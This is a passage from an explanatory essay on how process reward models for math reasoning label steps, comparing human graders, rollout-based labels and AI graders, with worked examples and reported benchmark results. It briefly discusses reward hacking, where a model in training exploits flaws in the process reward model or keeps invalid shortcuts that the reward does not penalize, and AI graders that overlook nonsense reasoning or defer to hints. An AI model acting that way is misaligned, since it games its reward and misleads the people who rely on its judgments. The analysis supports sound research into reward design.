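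Graders also make mistakes, so a grader who rejects a step and then learns that the answer is right has a reason to recheck the step. PRM800K's graders saw the answers partly for this purpose. If the step still looks invalid, the grader should keep the label.

### Counting the answer twice

Developers often reward the final answer separately because checking it automatically takes almost no effort. If the step labels also depend on whether that answer is correct, the total reward counts the same evidence twice.

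In the example with $b$ at 20%, the right answer raises the grader's confidence from 70% to 92%. Suppose she records 92%, and a developer assumes she hasn't seen the answer and updates on it again. The developer gets about 98%, although the evidence supports only 92%. If she had recorded 70%, the developer's calculation would have been correct.

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave a solution up to seven points for covering the standard steps and, separately, three for a correct answer. Of the 996 solutions with correct answers, 66 scored 3 or less for their steps, though some of these may have been valid solutions that took an unusual route. If a grader gives more points for the steps because the answer is right, the answer counts for more than its three points, and those 66 solutions become harder to tell from the rest.

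Step labels are most useful where they differ from the label on the answer, as when a solution with a right answer contains an invalid step or one with a wrong answer begins with valid steps. Yeadon and colleagues calculated how well a checker would do if it ignored the steps and flagged every solution with a wrong answer. It would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, for an average accuracy of 89% across the two groups. It would miss the other 24, which have right answers. Its labels depend only on the answer, so they add nothing if a developer already rewards the answer.

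The argument is weaker if the developer doesn't use the answer anywhere else. A grader who can't follow an olympiad step may label it more accurately by taking the answer into account. A process reward model trained on that label will later have to score solutions to problems with no reference answer. For that developer, the label may be the only way to use the evidence from the answer.

### Bias or inference?

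These points suggest that when a label records a step's validity, it is reasonable for the result to change the label only if the grader still has doubts after checking the step. The change should be no larger than Bayes' rule supports, given how often flawed solutions to such problems reach right answers. A larger change is outcome bias, as is any change to the label of a step that the grader can check completely.

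A result may also make a grader look again at a step. If she then finds an error that she could point out to someone who doesn't know the answer, her label is based on the text, and it doesn't matter what made her look.

Researchers could apply the test by giving the same solutions to two similar groups of graders and showing the answers to only one group. Suppose the graders without answers are 70% sure, on average, that olympiad solutions with right answers are sound, and that $b$ is about 60% for such solutions. If the graders with answers are about 79% sure, they are using the answers well. If they are 95% sure, most of the increase is bias. On simple multiplications, the two groups should give the same labels.

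The test is stricter when graders can only mark a step right or wrong, because small changes in confidence shouldn't change the mark. In the ten-step solution with one error, a grader with no other information should mark every step right, even though she knows one is wrong. If she marks a step wrong because it is unusual and the answer was wrong, a 10% chance of error is far too low to justify the mark.

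## What does a step label computed from rollouts measure?

A rollout label estimates the chance that a completer, the model that continues the solution from each step, will reach the right answer. This chance can be high after an invalid step and low after a valid one. A human grader who sees the final answer still reads the steps, but rollout labels need only a completer and a problem with a known answer. Developers like them because people who can check mathematics are expensive.

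### From a solution to a label

The *Math-Shepherd* team introduced the procedure for labeling steps. They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it many times. It works like this:

1. Cut a written solution after step $t$, and keep the problem and the first $t$ steps.
2. Have the completer write $K$ continuations from there, each ending in a final answer. The completer chooses its words partly at random, so the continuations differ.
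3. Compare each final answer with the correct one.
4. Set the label to the share of continuations that succeed (a soft label), or to 1 if any of them succeeds and 0 if none does (a hard label).

In the notation of *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), slightly simplified, the two labels are

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*), \qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{k}\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a^*),$$

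where $a_k$ is the final answer of continuation $k$, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise.

Suppose three pens cost $2, and a problem asks for the price of 18. The answer is $12, but a solver multiplies wrongly and gets $14. The completer writes eight continuations after each step. Two of the eight written after the second step correct the multiplication.

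| Step | Valid? | Continuations that reach $12 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 18 pens make 18/3 = 6 sets | yes | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 6 × 2 = 14 | no | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3. So the pens cost $14 | yes | none (the solution is finished) | 0 | 0 |

The hard labels put the first error one step too late. They mark the bad multiplication as correct and the last line as wrong, even though the last line follows correctly from the line before it.

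*Math-Shepherd* labeled the steps of about 440,000 solutions, using eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. It used hard labels for training, mainly because a standard language model can learn to output one of two special words without changes to its design.

Running eight continuations after every step takes a lot of computing. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computing with OmegaPRM, which finds the first error by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer, cuts it in the middle and runs the continuations from there. If any of them succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and if none does, it moves to the first half. The halving continues until one step is left. In one of their examples, the search cut the solution after steps 4, 6 and 7 and found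 success rates of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so it took step 7 as the first error.

For a solution with $M$ steps and $K$ continuations per cut, the number of continuations falls from $KM$ to about $K \log_2 M$, or from 128 to 32 when $M = 16$ and $K = 8$. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree so later searches can start from them. With the same amount of computation, Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labeling every step in turn.

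They also stopped cutting solutions at line breaks and instead divided each one by length into about 16 pieces. A piece that ends mid-equation still has a success rate, but it makes little sense to ask whether half an equation is valid.

A cruder method skips the extra continuations and labels every step with the solution's own result. In the pen example, all three steps would get 0, including the valid first one. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) uses such labels to train a model that scores intermediate steps.

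Copying is the rollout procedure with $K = 1$, because the rest of the original solution is one continuation from each of its steps. A single result is a poor label, but the model in training sees many solutions with similar openings. If a certain kind of opening leads to the right answer a share $q$ of the time and the model gives it the score $p$, the average squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2,$$

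which is smallest when $p = q$. Training therefore averages out much of the luck in the labels, and the model learns roughly the same success rate that soft rollout labels estimate. This may help explain why the reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained only on final answers agreed better with human step labels than with the answers themselves.

*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) states that copying uses data more efficiently than rollouts but produces less accurate estimates. *OVM* itself warns that training on results may take considerably more data than training on step labels.

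### A success rate, however many samples

A soft label estimates, from a random sample of $K$ continuations, the probability $q$ that this completer will reach the right answer from this point. Its typical error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$, which is about 18 percentage points when $q$ is 50% and $K$ is 8. In that case, the label is exactly 0.5 only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time it is 0.25 or lower or 0.75 or higher. Because a model trained to match the exact share of successes would partly be fitting this sampling noise, Li and colleagues train theirs to predict the number of successes among the continuations.

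More continuations make the estimate more accurate. *GenPRM* (2025) uses more of them for harder problems. It runs 128 continuations per step if the estimated success rate at the start is below 10%, 32 if it is at least 90%, and 64 in between. With 128 continuations, the typical error at a success rate of 50% falls to about 4 percentage points.

Sampling more continuations does not make the success rate a measure of a step's validity. After the invalid cancellation of the sixes in 16/64, the completer only has to add 1/4 and 1/2, so nearly every continuation reaches 3/4. The soft label is close to 1 and the hard label is almost certainly 1, whether the completer writes one continuation or a million. More continuations can even make hard labels worse, because a completer that samples freely has some small chance of reaching the right answer from almost any point. With enough attempts, almost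 every step would get a 1.

The success rate also depends on the completer. *Math-Shepherd* compared human labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems with the labels from several completers, and larger completers came closer to the human labels. The paper also tested two versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, one trained with the problems the steps came from and one trained without them. The version that had not seen those problems matched the human labels much less closely. Both versions labeled the same steps, so the difference came from the completer's training.

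Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, distinguish process reward models, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will succeed. In their view, rollout labels bring the principles of a value model into the training of a process reward model, and the basic flaw is the attempt to evaluate "deterministic current-step correctness based on potential future outcomes". *SCAN* (2025) also notes that the rollout score differs significantly from the correctness of the step, because the completer makes its own mistakes. But a completer that never made mistakes would not solve the problem, since it would also get from the cancelled sixes to 3/4.

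Chen and colleagues tested how well two models detect errors, one that estimates correctness and one that estimates future success. The correctness model did better on early steps and the success model on later ones. One likely reason is that a mistake near the end leaves little room to recover, so invalid steps more often coincide with a low chance of success. They then built a model with two outputs, one trained on whether each step is correct and one on the chance of success, and used a weighted sum of the two to guide the search for solutions.

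Sometimes a developer wants to know the chance of success itself. A program that chooses which of several unfinished solutions to continue should pick the one most likely to succeed, because a valid opening is no use if the model can't finish it. *OVM* recommends training on results for this purpose.

The label also describes the whole opening of a solution, not the step at its end. The last line of the pen solution gets 0 because of the bad multiplication before it. One way to isolate the step is to look at the change in the success rate. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes such a reward, proposed by Setlur and colleagues in 2024, which adds to the success rate a multiple of

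$$q_t - q_{t-1},$$

the amount by which step $t$ raised or lowered the chance of success for a reference model. In the pen example, the soft label falls by 0.75 at the multiplication and by 0.25 at the last line, so the largest drop is at the real error. But there is almost no drop at the cancelled sixes, because the completer could solve 16/64 + 1/2 from the start and can still solve it after the cancellation.

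### Error rates with eight continuations

Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, show a solution with an obvious error in its sixth step. In some continuations, the completer corrected the error and reached the right answer, so the usual rule would label the step right. A completer can also reach the right answer by ignoring the bad step and starting again, or by making a second error that cancels the first. Sun, Du and colleagues instead compare the success rate after a step with the rate when starting from the problem alone.

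If each continuation rescues an invalid step with probability $r$, the step gets a hard label of 1 with probability

$$1 - (1 - r)^K.$$

With eight continuations, an invalid step with a 10% rescue rate gets the label "right" 57% of the time, since $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$. At a rescue rate of 40%, this rises to 98%. A valid step is mislabeled "wrong" if all eight continuations fail, which happens 17% of the time when each one has a 20% chance of success, since $0.8^8 = 0.17$.

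The same formula applies to valid and invalid steps, because the procedure uses only the success rate. The table gives the chance that a step gets a hard label of 1.

| Success rate of one continuation | 8 continuations | 32 continuations | 128 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% | 72% |
| 10% | 57% | 97% | nearly 100% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 98% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

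These figures are the false positive rates for invalid steps, and subtracting them from 100% gives the false negative rates for valid steps. More continuations raise the figure in every row, which reduces false negatives for valid steps on hard problems but increases false positives for invalid steps on all problems. If a valid step and an invalid step have the same success rate, no value of $K$ can distinguish them.

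Soft labels avoid the jump from 0 to 1, but they can still rank an invalid step above a valid one. On average, an invalid step with a rescue rate of 40% gets 0.4, while a valid step with a success rate of 20% gets 0.2.

These errors can do more damage in a binary search. Suppose the first error in an eight-step solution is in step 3 and the completer recovers from it 10% of the time. The search first cuts after step 4, and there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight continuations succeeds. If one does, the search moves to steps 5 to 8 and never returns to the first half. It then labels a later step as the first error and every step before it, including step 3, as correct. Luo and colleagues assume there are no false positives or false negatives when they describe the search.

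A stronger completer would fail less often after valid steps, but it would also be better at finding and repairing mistakes after invalid ones. The success rates in this example are invented, and the error rates are calculated from them, assuming eight continuations and hard labels.

| Completer | Success after a valid step | Success after an invalid step | Valid step gets "wrong" | Invalid step gets "right" |
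|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 2% | 17% | 15% |
| Medium | 40% | 10% | 2% | 57% |
| Strong | 80% | 40% | almost never | 98% |

The weak completer makes both kinds of error at about the same rate. The strong one almost never rejects a valid step, but it accepts nearly every invalid one. In the extreme case, a completer that has memorized the answer could reach it from any step, so every step would get a label of 1. In the *Math-Shepherd* tests, practice on the same problems improved a completer's labels, which suggests that the practice removed more false negatives than it added false positives on those grade-school steps. The balance could easily differ for another completer or set of problems.

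A question's difficulty affects the label in the same way as the completer's strength. Luo and colleagues point out that a question that is too hard for the model produces false negatives, and one that is too easy produces false positives. They had the model attempt each of 12,000 training questions 32 times and dropped those it always or never got right. But a question that the model solves 95% of the time still has an 81% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in 32 attempts, which keeps it in the set, and an invalid step in such an easy question is probably easy to recover from.

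### How far to trust a positive label

A hard label of 1 can mean that one continuation succeeded or that all of them did. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined this ambiguity in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, using problems with images and 16 continuations per step. At least one continuation succeeded for more than 96% of the 3.17 million steps, so almost every step had a positive label.

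A Beta distribution can describe the unknown success rate $r$ of a step. It is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $a$ and $b$. With $a = b = 1$ the curve is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible in advance. Bayes' rule adds one to $a$ for each success and one to $b$ for each failure, so after $k$ successes in $K$ continuations the new Beta distribution has parameters $a + k$ and $b + K - k$.

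They call a step reliable if its success rate is at least some threshold $\tau$. The chance that a step with a positive label is unreliable is then the share of the new curve that lies below the threshold:

$$\eta(k) = \Pr(r < \tau \mid k \text{ successes}), \qquad r \mid k \sim \text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + K - k).$$

They prove that this chance falls with every additional success. The table gives it for eight continuations, a flat starting curve and two possible thresholds.

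| Successes out of 8 | Hard label | Chance that the success rate is below 50% | Chance that it is below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 | 91% | 26% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 6 | 1 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 1 | 0.2% | nearly 0% |

All five steps get the same hard label, though the evidence for a high success rate is far weaker in the first row than in the last. The researchers argue that positive labels based on one or two successes behave like reversed labels in training, because those successes often happen for incidental reasons, such as a later correction.

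"Unreliable" in this model means that the completer seldom succeeds from the step. If all eight continuations from the cancelled sixes reach 3/4, the formula gives a 0.2% chance that the label is unreliable at the 50% threshold, even though the step is invalid. If only one of eight continuations from a valid opening to an olympiad problem succeeds, the chance is 98%. The researchers recognize part of this problem when they note that steps with few successes are a mixture of hard cases and false positives. The Beta distribution can't separate the two because it uses only the number of successes.

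### Compared with outcome bias in people

Baron and Hershey's students rated the man who passed up $200 for an 80% chance of $300 more favorably when he won than when he lost, but each case included only one result. Over a thousand plays, he would have won about $240 per game on average, more than the $200 he gave up. For someone who cares only about the average sum, gambling was therefore the better choice. Averaging is the right correction for a gamble because its quality depends on the chances of its possible results.

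Rollouts correct for outcome bias. If a solver starts well and slips in the last line, most other continuations from the opening will probably succeed, so the opening gets a high label despite the solver's wrong answer. Rollouts also avoid hindsight bias. The completer is given only the text before the cut, not the original ending, so the soft label estimates how foreseeable success was at that point. Fischhoff's students had to make the same kind of estimate about the Gurkha war, but they could not rerun the war from 1814.

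But a step in a written argument is not a gamble, because its validity depends on the lines before it and the rules of mathematics, and later results cannot change that. Averaging over rollouts removes the luck of a single result, but the label still treats success as validity. Labels copied from the solution's own result have both problems, at least until training averages out the luck.

The error in using rollout labels arises differently from outcome bias in people. A person who shows outcome bias has read the case and could have rated the decision without the result, but lets the result change the rating. The rollout procedure has no judge, so there is no earlier rating for a result to shift and no belief in a conclusion to make an argument seem stronger than it is. Strictly speaking, the definition of outcome bias doesn't fit, because it requires a judge to whom the result adds nothing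 relevant. A rollout label is computed only from results, and for someone who can't check the step, those results are real evidence about it. The mistake comes later, when a developer treats the label as a judgment of whether the step is valid.

The remedies differ for the same reason. A human grader can read the premises before the conclusion, or work without seeing the answer, but a rollout label can't be computed without the correct answer. The errors of rollout labels are also easier to predict. Once researchers know how often a completer succeeds after valid and invalid steps, they can calculate the error rates for any number of continuations. They need experiments to learn how much a right answer sways a human grader.

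## How often are rollout labels wrong, and can they be repaired?

Researchers found that rollout labels disagreed with human labels on about a third of steps. Several repairs reduce the disagreement, and models trained on the best repaired labels have found errors better than models trained on human labels. But no repair that uses only success rates can catch the cancelled sixes, because the completer succeeds as often after that step as before it.

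### Comparing rollout labels with human labels

*SCAN* tested rollout labels on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest error. Two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion, served as completers, each writing eight rollouts from every step. The predicted error was the first step from which all eight of a completer's rollouts failed. If there was no such step, the solution was predicted to be correct.

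The prediction differed from the experts' verdict on 56.2% of solutions with the larger Llama model and 51.8% with the larger Qwen model. The test is strict, since a prediction one step off counts as wrong. But a procedure that never found an error would be wrong on 65% of these solutions, which is not much worse.

To find out why some labels were wrong, the researchers also had each completer attempt every problem 16 times. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on problems the completer seldom solved, where it could fail even from a valid step. When labels placed the error too late, the completer had usually repaired the first mistake and failed only after later ones accumulated. With the Qwen model, the late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved, while with the Llama model they were spread more evenly. Labels were most accurate on problems the completer usually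 solved, and when they misplaced an error there, they tended to put it slightly too late.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* compares hard labels with human labels for each step in a test set from PRM800K. Labels from seven completers matched the human labels on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps, and larger completers did no better. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and its 7-billion version both reached 66.5%, while a general model with 32 billion reached 63.1%.

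These match rates are low even for a two-way choice. The paper also gives each completer an F1 score, which combines the share of wrong steps that the labels catch with the share of "wrong" labels that are deserved. If $A$ is the match rate and $F$ the F1 score, the share of all steps that are wrong and labeled wrong is

$$c = \frac{F(1-A)}{2(1-F)},$$

and the share that are right and labeled right is $A - c$. For the 32-billion model, $A - c$ is 41%, so at most 59% of the test steps can be wrong. For the smallest model, $c$ is 40%, so at most 60% can be right. Giving every step the same label would therefore match the human labels up to 60% of the time, depending on the exact mix, and the rollout labels did only slightly better than that.

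### Models trained on unrepaired labels

A process reward model learns from many labels at once, so it might average out their mistakes. Researchers test this by having the trained model look for the first error in each ProcessBench solution. The score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of the percentage of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error and the percentage of error-free solutions that it passes. A model can't score well by passing nearly every solution, since one that finds 4% of the first errors and passes 95% of the error-free solutions gets only 7.7.

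Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of labels. It scored 40.1 when trained on rollout labels for 860,000 solutions and 56.5 when trained on human labels for 264,000. The model trained on rollout labels did better on grade-school problems (74.0 against 68.2) but much worse on olympiad problems. On the hardest collection, it found 12.1% of the errors and passed 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on human labels found 29.8% and passed 86.3%.

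The gap was widest for solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, where outcome bias would do the most harm. Averaged over the four collections, a model trained on *Math-Shepherd* rollout labels found the faulty step in 3.8% of these solutions, while the model trained on human labels found it in 38.2%. Most rollouts from such a step presumably succeed, so the labels seldom mark it as wrong and the model has little chance to learn to spot such errors.

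### Four repairs

The noise-aware study targets rollouts that succeed only because the completer noticed the mistake and fixed it. An AI judge checks whether each successful rollout later corrects the step in question. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the pen problem, a solver writes 6 × 2 = 14 and two of eight rollouts correct it. Both successes are then counted as failures, and the step is labeled "wrong".

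The repair raised the match with human labels to between 66.7% and 71.0%, depending on the completer and the judge. It also has a cost that the match rate hides. For the completer and judge that the researchers used to build their training data, the match rate rose from 66.5% to 69.3% and the F1 score from 0.671 to 0.729. By the formula above, the wrong steps that the labels caught rose from 34% to 41% of all steps, but the right steps that they passed fell from 32% to 28%. For every seven wrong steps it caught, the repair rejected about four valid ones. (This takes the F1 score to be about wrong steps. The paper doesn't say so, but the repair can only turn "right" labels into "wrong" ones, and the reported scores would be impossible if they were about right steps.)

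A model trained on the raw labels scored 30.4 at finding errors, and one trained on the repaired labels scored 44.3. The researchers then retrained the model three times. Each time, if a label differed too much from the model's own score, they replaced it with that score. This raised the error-finding result to 57.4. In one example, a solution includes the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). The model trained on raw labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, and the final model gave it 35.8.

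The main repair in *SCAN* deals with the opposite problem, valid steps that look bad because the completer is weak. It divides a step's success rate $c$ by the completer's success rate $s$ on the whole problem:

$$\hat{c} = \min\left(\frac{c}{s},\, 1\right).$$

If the completer solves a problem 25% of the time and still succeeds 25% of the time after a step, the step now gets 1 instead of 0.25. If the success rate after the step falls to 5%, the step gets 0.2. But a valid step still gets 0 if all eight rollouts from it happened to fail, because zero divided by the original success rate is zero.

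The researchers combined the division with two other measures. They ran rollouts only on problems that the completer solved often enough, and they used soft labels for the two steps before each predicted error, since the true error often lies there. Together, these reduced the share of mislabeled solutions from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama model and from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen model. Part of that reduction probably comes from leaving out hard problems rather than correcting their labels. A model trained on 101,000 solutions labeled by the 1.5-billion-parameter completer scored 56.8 at finding errors, about the same as the model trained on human labels. In a small check by error type, it found 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. One would expect success rates to teach a model most about mistakes that usually lead to a wrong answer.

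Zhang and colleagues made the most effective repair by having a 72-billion-parameter language model check every solution step by step. They kept a solution only if the model and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was, and in one test only about 40% of solutions met this condition. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 40.2 when trained on unfiltered rollout labels and 73.5 when trained on filtered data built in much the same way. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 78.3.

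Much of this gain probably comes from the AI grader. In the test that kept 40% of the solutions, the filtered data did about as well as the grader's own labels on all the solutions. The quality of the rollout labels still matters. *SCAN* added an AI grader to both kinds of rollout labels and scored 52.5 with raw labels and 60.8 with repaired ones. *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, drops the rollouts and has a language model compare each step with a reference solution. When they checked labels by hand, the two methods had complementary strengths in precision and recall, which also suggests combining them.

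A simpler filter is to require more than one successful rollout before calling a step right. Li and colleagues, who studied problems with images, argued that labels based on one or two successes are especially harmful. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the requirement in stages to seven successes out of eight, their models became steadily worse at both finding errors and choosing answers. A stricter cutoff also rejects valid steps on hard problems, and in their data this seems to have hurt more than removing false positives helped.

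The last repair, which Setlur and colleagues proposed in *Rewarding Progress* (2024), scores a step by subtracting the chance of success before it from the chance after it. *GenPRM* instead divides the success rate after the step by the rate before it, and labels the step right if the ratio is at least 0.8.

With this rule, the *GenPRM* model scored 75.2 at finding errors, compared with 73.2 for ordinary hard labels. Requiring a ratio of at least 1, so that no step may lower the success rate, gave 72.3, worse than no repair. Sampling noise can explain this. Suppose a valid step leaves the true success rate at 50%, and the completer writes 64 rollouts before the step and 64 after it. The measured rate will fall by chance about 47% of the time, and the strict rule will then reject the step. A cutoff of 0.8 rejects the step only about 10% of the time.

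The same problem affects *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write tests that expose bugs in programs. It uses a cutoff of 0.9 with only eight rollouts per step, so one fewer success than before is enough for a "wrong" label. A step that leaves the success rate at 50% gets that label 40% of the time. The method also requires an AI grader to agree on every step, which should remove most of these mistakes but also discard many sound solutions.

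### What the repairs do to the cancelled sixes

The table applies each repair to three steps. The completer always solves the fraction and pen problems from scratch. It solves the hard problem one time in eight, whether it starts from scratch or from a valid opening. The last row assumes that the AI grader judges correctly.

| Label | Cancelling the sixes (invalid, 8 of 8 succeed) | 6 × 2 = 14 (invalid, 2 of 8 succeed) | Valid opening to a hard problem (1 of 8 succeeds) |
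|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | right | right | right |
| Soft label | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Discard rollouts that revise the step | right | wrong | right |
| Divide by success rate on the problem | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Compare with success rate before the step | right | wrong | right |
| Keep only if an AI grader agrees | dropped | dropped | kept |

Comparing success rates before and after a step catches the pen error and stops penalizing the valid opening for the difficulty of the problem. It doesn't catch the invalid cancelling of the sixes in 16/64, because the ratio of the two rates is 1, the same as for the valid step of dividing top and bottom by 16. A formula that uses only these success rates can't distinguish two steps that have the same rates before and after.

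Discarding revised rollouts doesn't help either, because 1/4 is the right value and the rollouts have no wrong value to correct. The judge in the noise-aware study might still reject the step, since its instructions also include checking whether the step is mathematically valid. The label would then come entirely from the judge's reading of the step.

When the AI grader marks a solution wrong but the rollouts mark it right, the filter removes the solution from the training set without correcting the label. The filtered data therefore contains few right-answer solutions with an invalid step marked as invalid. A model can still learn about such steps from problems where they lead to a wrong answer. For example, cancelling the sixes in 26/64 gives 2/4, and most rollouts from there will fail unless the completer corrects the error. A model trained on enough of these failures may learn to mark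 the method as invalid in general. That may be how the filtered 7-billion-parameter model learned to find the faulty step in 53.9% of right-answer solutions that had one.

### Human labels as the yardstick

Both checks of rollout labels use human labels as the ground truth, but the labelers could see the correct answer. If they were more lenient with solutions that reached it, they would tend to accept the same invalid steps that rollouts label as correct, and the rollout labels would seem more accurate than they are.

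Suppose rollouts pass 90% of the invalid steps in solutions with right answers, so only 10% of their labels on these steps are correct. If human graders pass 10% of the same steps, and the two make mistakes independently, their labels will match on $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%, of the steps. If the human graders pass 40%, the labels will match on $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6$, or 42%. The rollout labels would seem more than twice as accurate, although only the human labels had changed. The effect should be larger on ProcessBench, where half the solutions have right answers, than on PRM800K, where few do.

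Other features of the human labels make rollouts look worse than they are. The ProcessBench experts counted missing justifications as errors, even though a completer can easily continue from an argument with a gap. The experts also disagreed with each other, especially on olympiad problems, so even perfect labels would not always match theirs. It is therefore hard to say whether the true error rate of rollout labels is above or below the measured one.

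Using human labels as the standard also affects comparisons between models. A model trained on PRM800K learned from the labels of people who saw the answer and followed detailed instructions about what counts as an error, and ProcessBench compares its judgments with the labels of other people who saw the answer. Some of its lead over models trained on rollouts may therefore come from shared conventions. Its lead on solutions with right answers but faulty steps is harder to explain this way, because leniency in the human labels should have reduced it.

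### Are success labels what developers need?

These repairs all assume that a step label should record validity. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should instead help a model reach right answers. They point out that a model may have to write trivial or repetitive steps before it finds a route that works. Programs that search among unfinished solutions also need scores that help them reach right answers. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, accepts both uses, with a process reward model serving as either a value model or a reward model.

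If the defenders are right, rollout labels should do better at choosing answers than at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested both. To test the first, they had a model write eight solutions to each problem in seven collections, had the process reward model pick one, and counted how often the chosen solution's final answer was right.

| Training labels | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing answers (% right) |
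|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts, the team's own data | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| AI grader, the same solutions | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human graders (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9 |
| Rollouts filtered by an AI grader | 73.5 | 67.6 |
| No model, most common answer | – | 66.2 |

Among the three middle sources (the team's rollouts, the AI grader and the human graders), human labels were the best for finding errors and the worst for choosing answers, and the team's rollout labels were the reverse. This supports the defenders only weakly, because the three differ by a single point at choosing answers and all of them did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers.

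The comparison may also be unfair to rollout labels. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying its step scores, which makes sense if each score is the chance that one step is valid. But a score for the chance of success already reflects all the earlier steps, so multiplying counts the same problems repeatedly. When Zhang and colleagues used only the last step's score, models trained on rollouts chose answers significantly better, while models trained on human or AI labels did worse.

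The *SCAN* results are stronger evidence for the defence. The best *SCAN* model, trained only on rollout labels, chose the right answer as often as Zhang and colleagues' filtered model (70.1% each on four collections), but scored 59.1 at finding errors, compared with 73.5 for the filtered model. Zhang and colleagues report a similar pattern for models with 72 billion parameters. An outcome reward model chose the right answer 68.9% of the time and their best process reward model 69.3%, but they scored 38.9 and 78.3 at finding errors. A model can evidently be good at choosing answers without reliably identifying which step went wrong.

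In the noise-aware study, as the score for finding errors rose from 30.4 to 44.3 to 57.4, the share of chosen answers that were right rose from 71.5% to 74.7% to 75.9%. The model trained on raw labels did worse than the solver's single most likely answer, which was right 72.7% of the time, and the best model only matched the most common answer, which was right 75.8% of the time. Very poor labels seem to hurt both error-finding and the choice of answers, but once the labels are reasonably good, better error-finding seems to improve the choice of answers only a little.

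Testing a model by having it choose among solutions also scores only the final answer. A model that picks the solution with the cancelled sixes gets full credit, and one that rejects it in favor of a careful solution with a slip in the last line gets none. Zhang and colleagues point out that this can lower the score of a model that judges steps well and inflate the scores of models that tolerate flawed solutions with right answers. The test therefore can't show whether success labels are good enough when someone, such as a student or proof reviewer, will rely on the working.

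Success labels are also riskier as a training reward than as a guide for search. A search program uses the label only to solve the problem at hand, so an invalid step that happens to lead to the answer does no harm. But a model in training keeps whatever habits the reward allows, and if cancelling digits earns as much as proper division on problems where both work, the reward on those problems doesn't favor division. Gan and colleagues limit a related risk, that the model learns to exploit flaws in the process reward model, by counting step scores only when the finished test both exposes the bug and predicts the correct output. Among those successes, only the step scores can distinguish good reasoning from bad, so any invalid step that was labeled as good will still be rewarded.

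## Do AI graders judge steps by the result?

The most effective way to fix rollout labels is to have an AI grader check every step, but this helps only if the grader judges the step itself and ignores the solution's result. The grader sees the solution's final answer, and developers may also show it the reference answer. In the most direct test so far, AI graders from 2026 rarely missed reasoning that researchers had turned into nonsense while keeping the right answer. Subtle errors are harder to catch. In experiments with other hints, AI graders often dropped a correct verdict to agree with what someone had told them.

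### Nonsense that ends in the right answer

CALM, a benchmark by Ye and colleagues, tested AI graders from 2024 for twelve biases. They called one of these fallacy oversight, the tendency to ignore logical errors in the steps and look only at whether the final result is correct. The test has four stages:

1. For a question with a known answer, GPT-4-Turbo writes two solutions that both reach it. One is clear, and the other is just as correct but muddled.
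2. The grader picks the better solution.
3. GPT-4-Turbo rewrites the clear solution so that its reasoning is wrong throughout but its conclusion stays the same.
4. The grader picks again. The muddled solution is now the better one, so a grader that reads the reasoning should change its verdict.

In one question, a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The rewritten solution divides the book's price in a parallel universe by a number of unicorn horns, subtracts the square root of a dragon's scale, and correctly concludes that the pen costs $1.

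Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, reran the test on 500 pairs of solutions with two of CALM's original graders and five newer ones. Even a grader that detected every flaw would sometimes return to its first verdict by chance, so they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

| Grader | Verdict unchanged | Flaws overlooked beyond chance | Preferred the muddled solution from the start (approx.) |
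|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 35% | 14% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3% | 1% | 1% |
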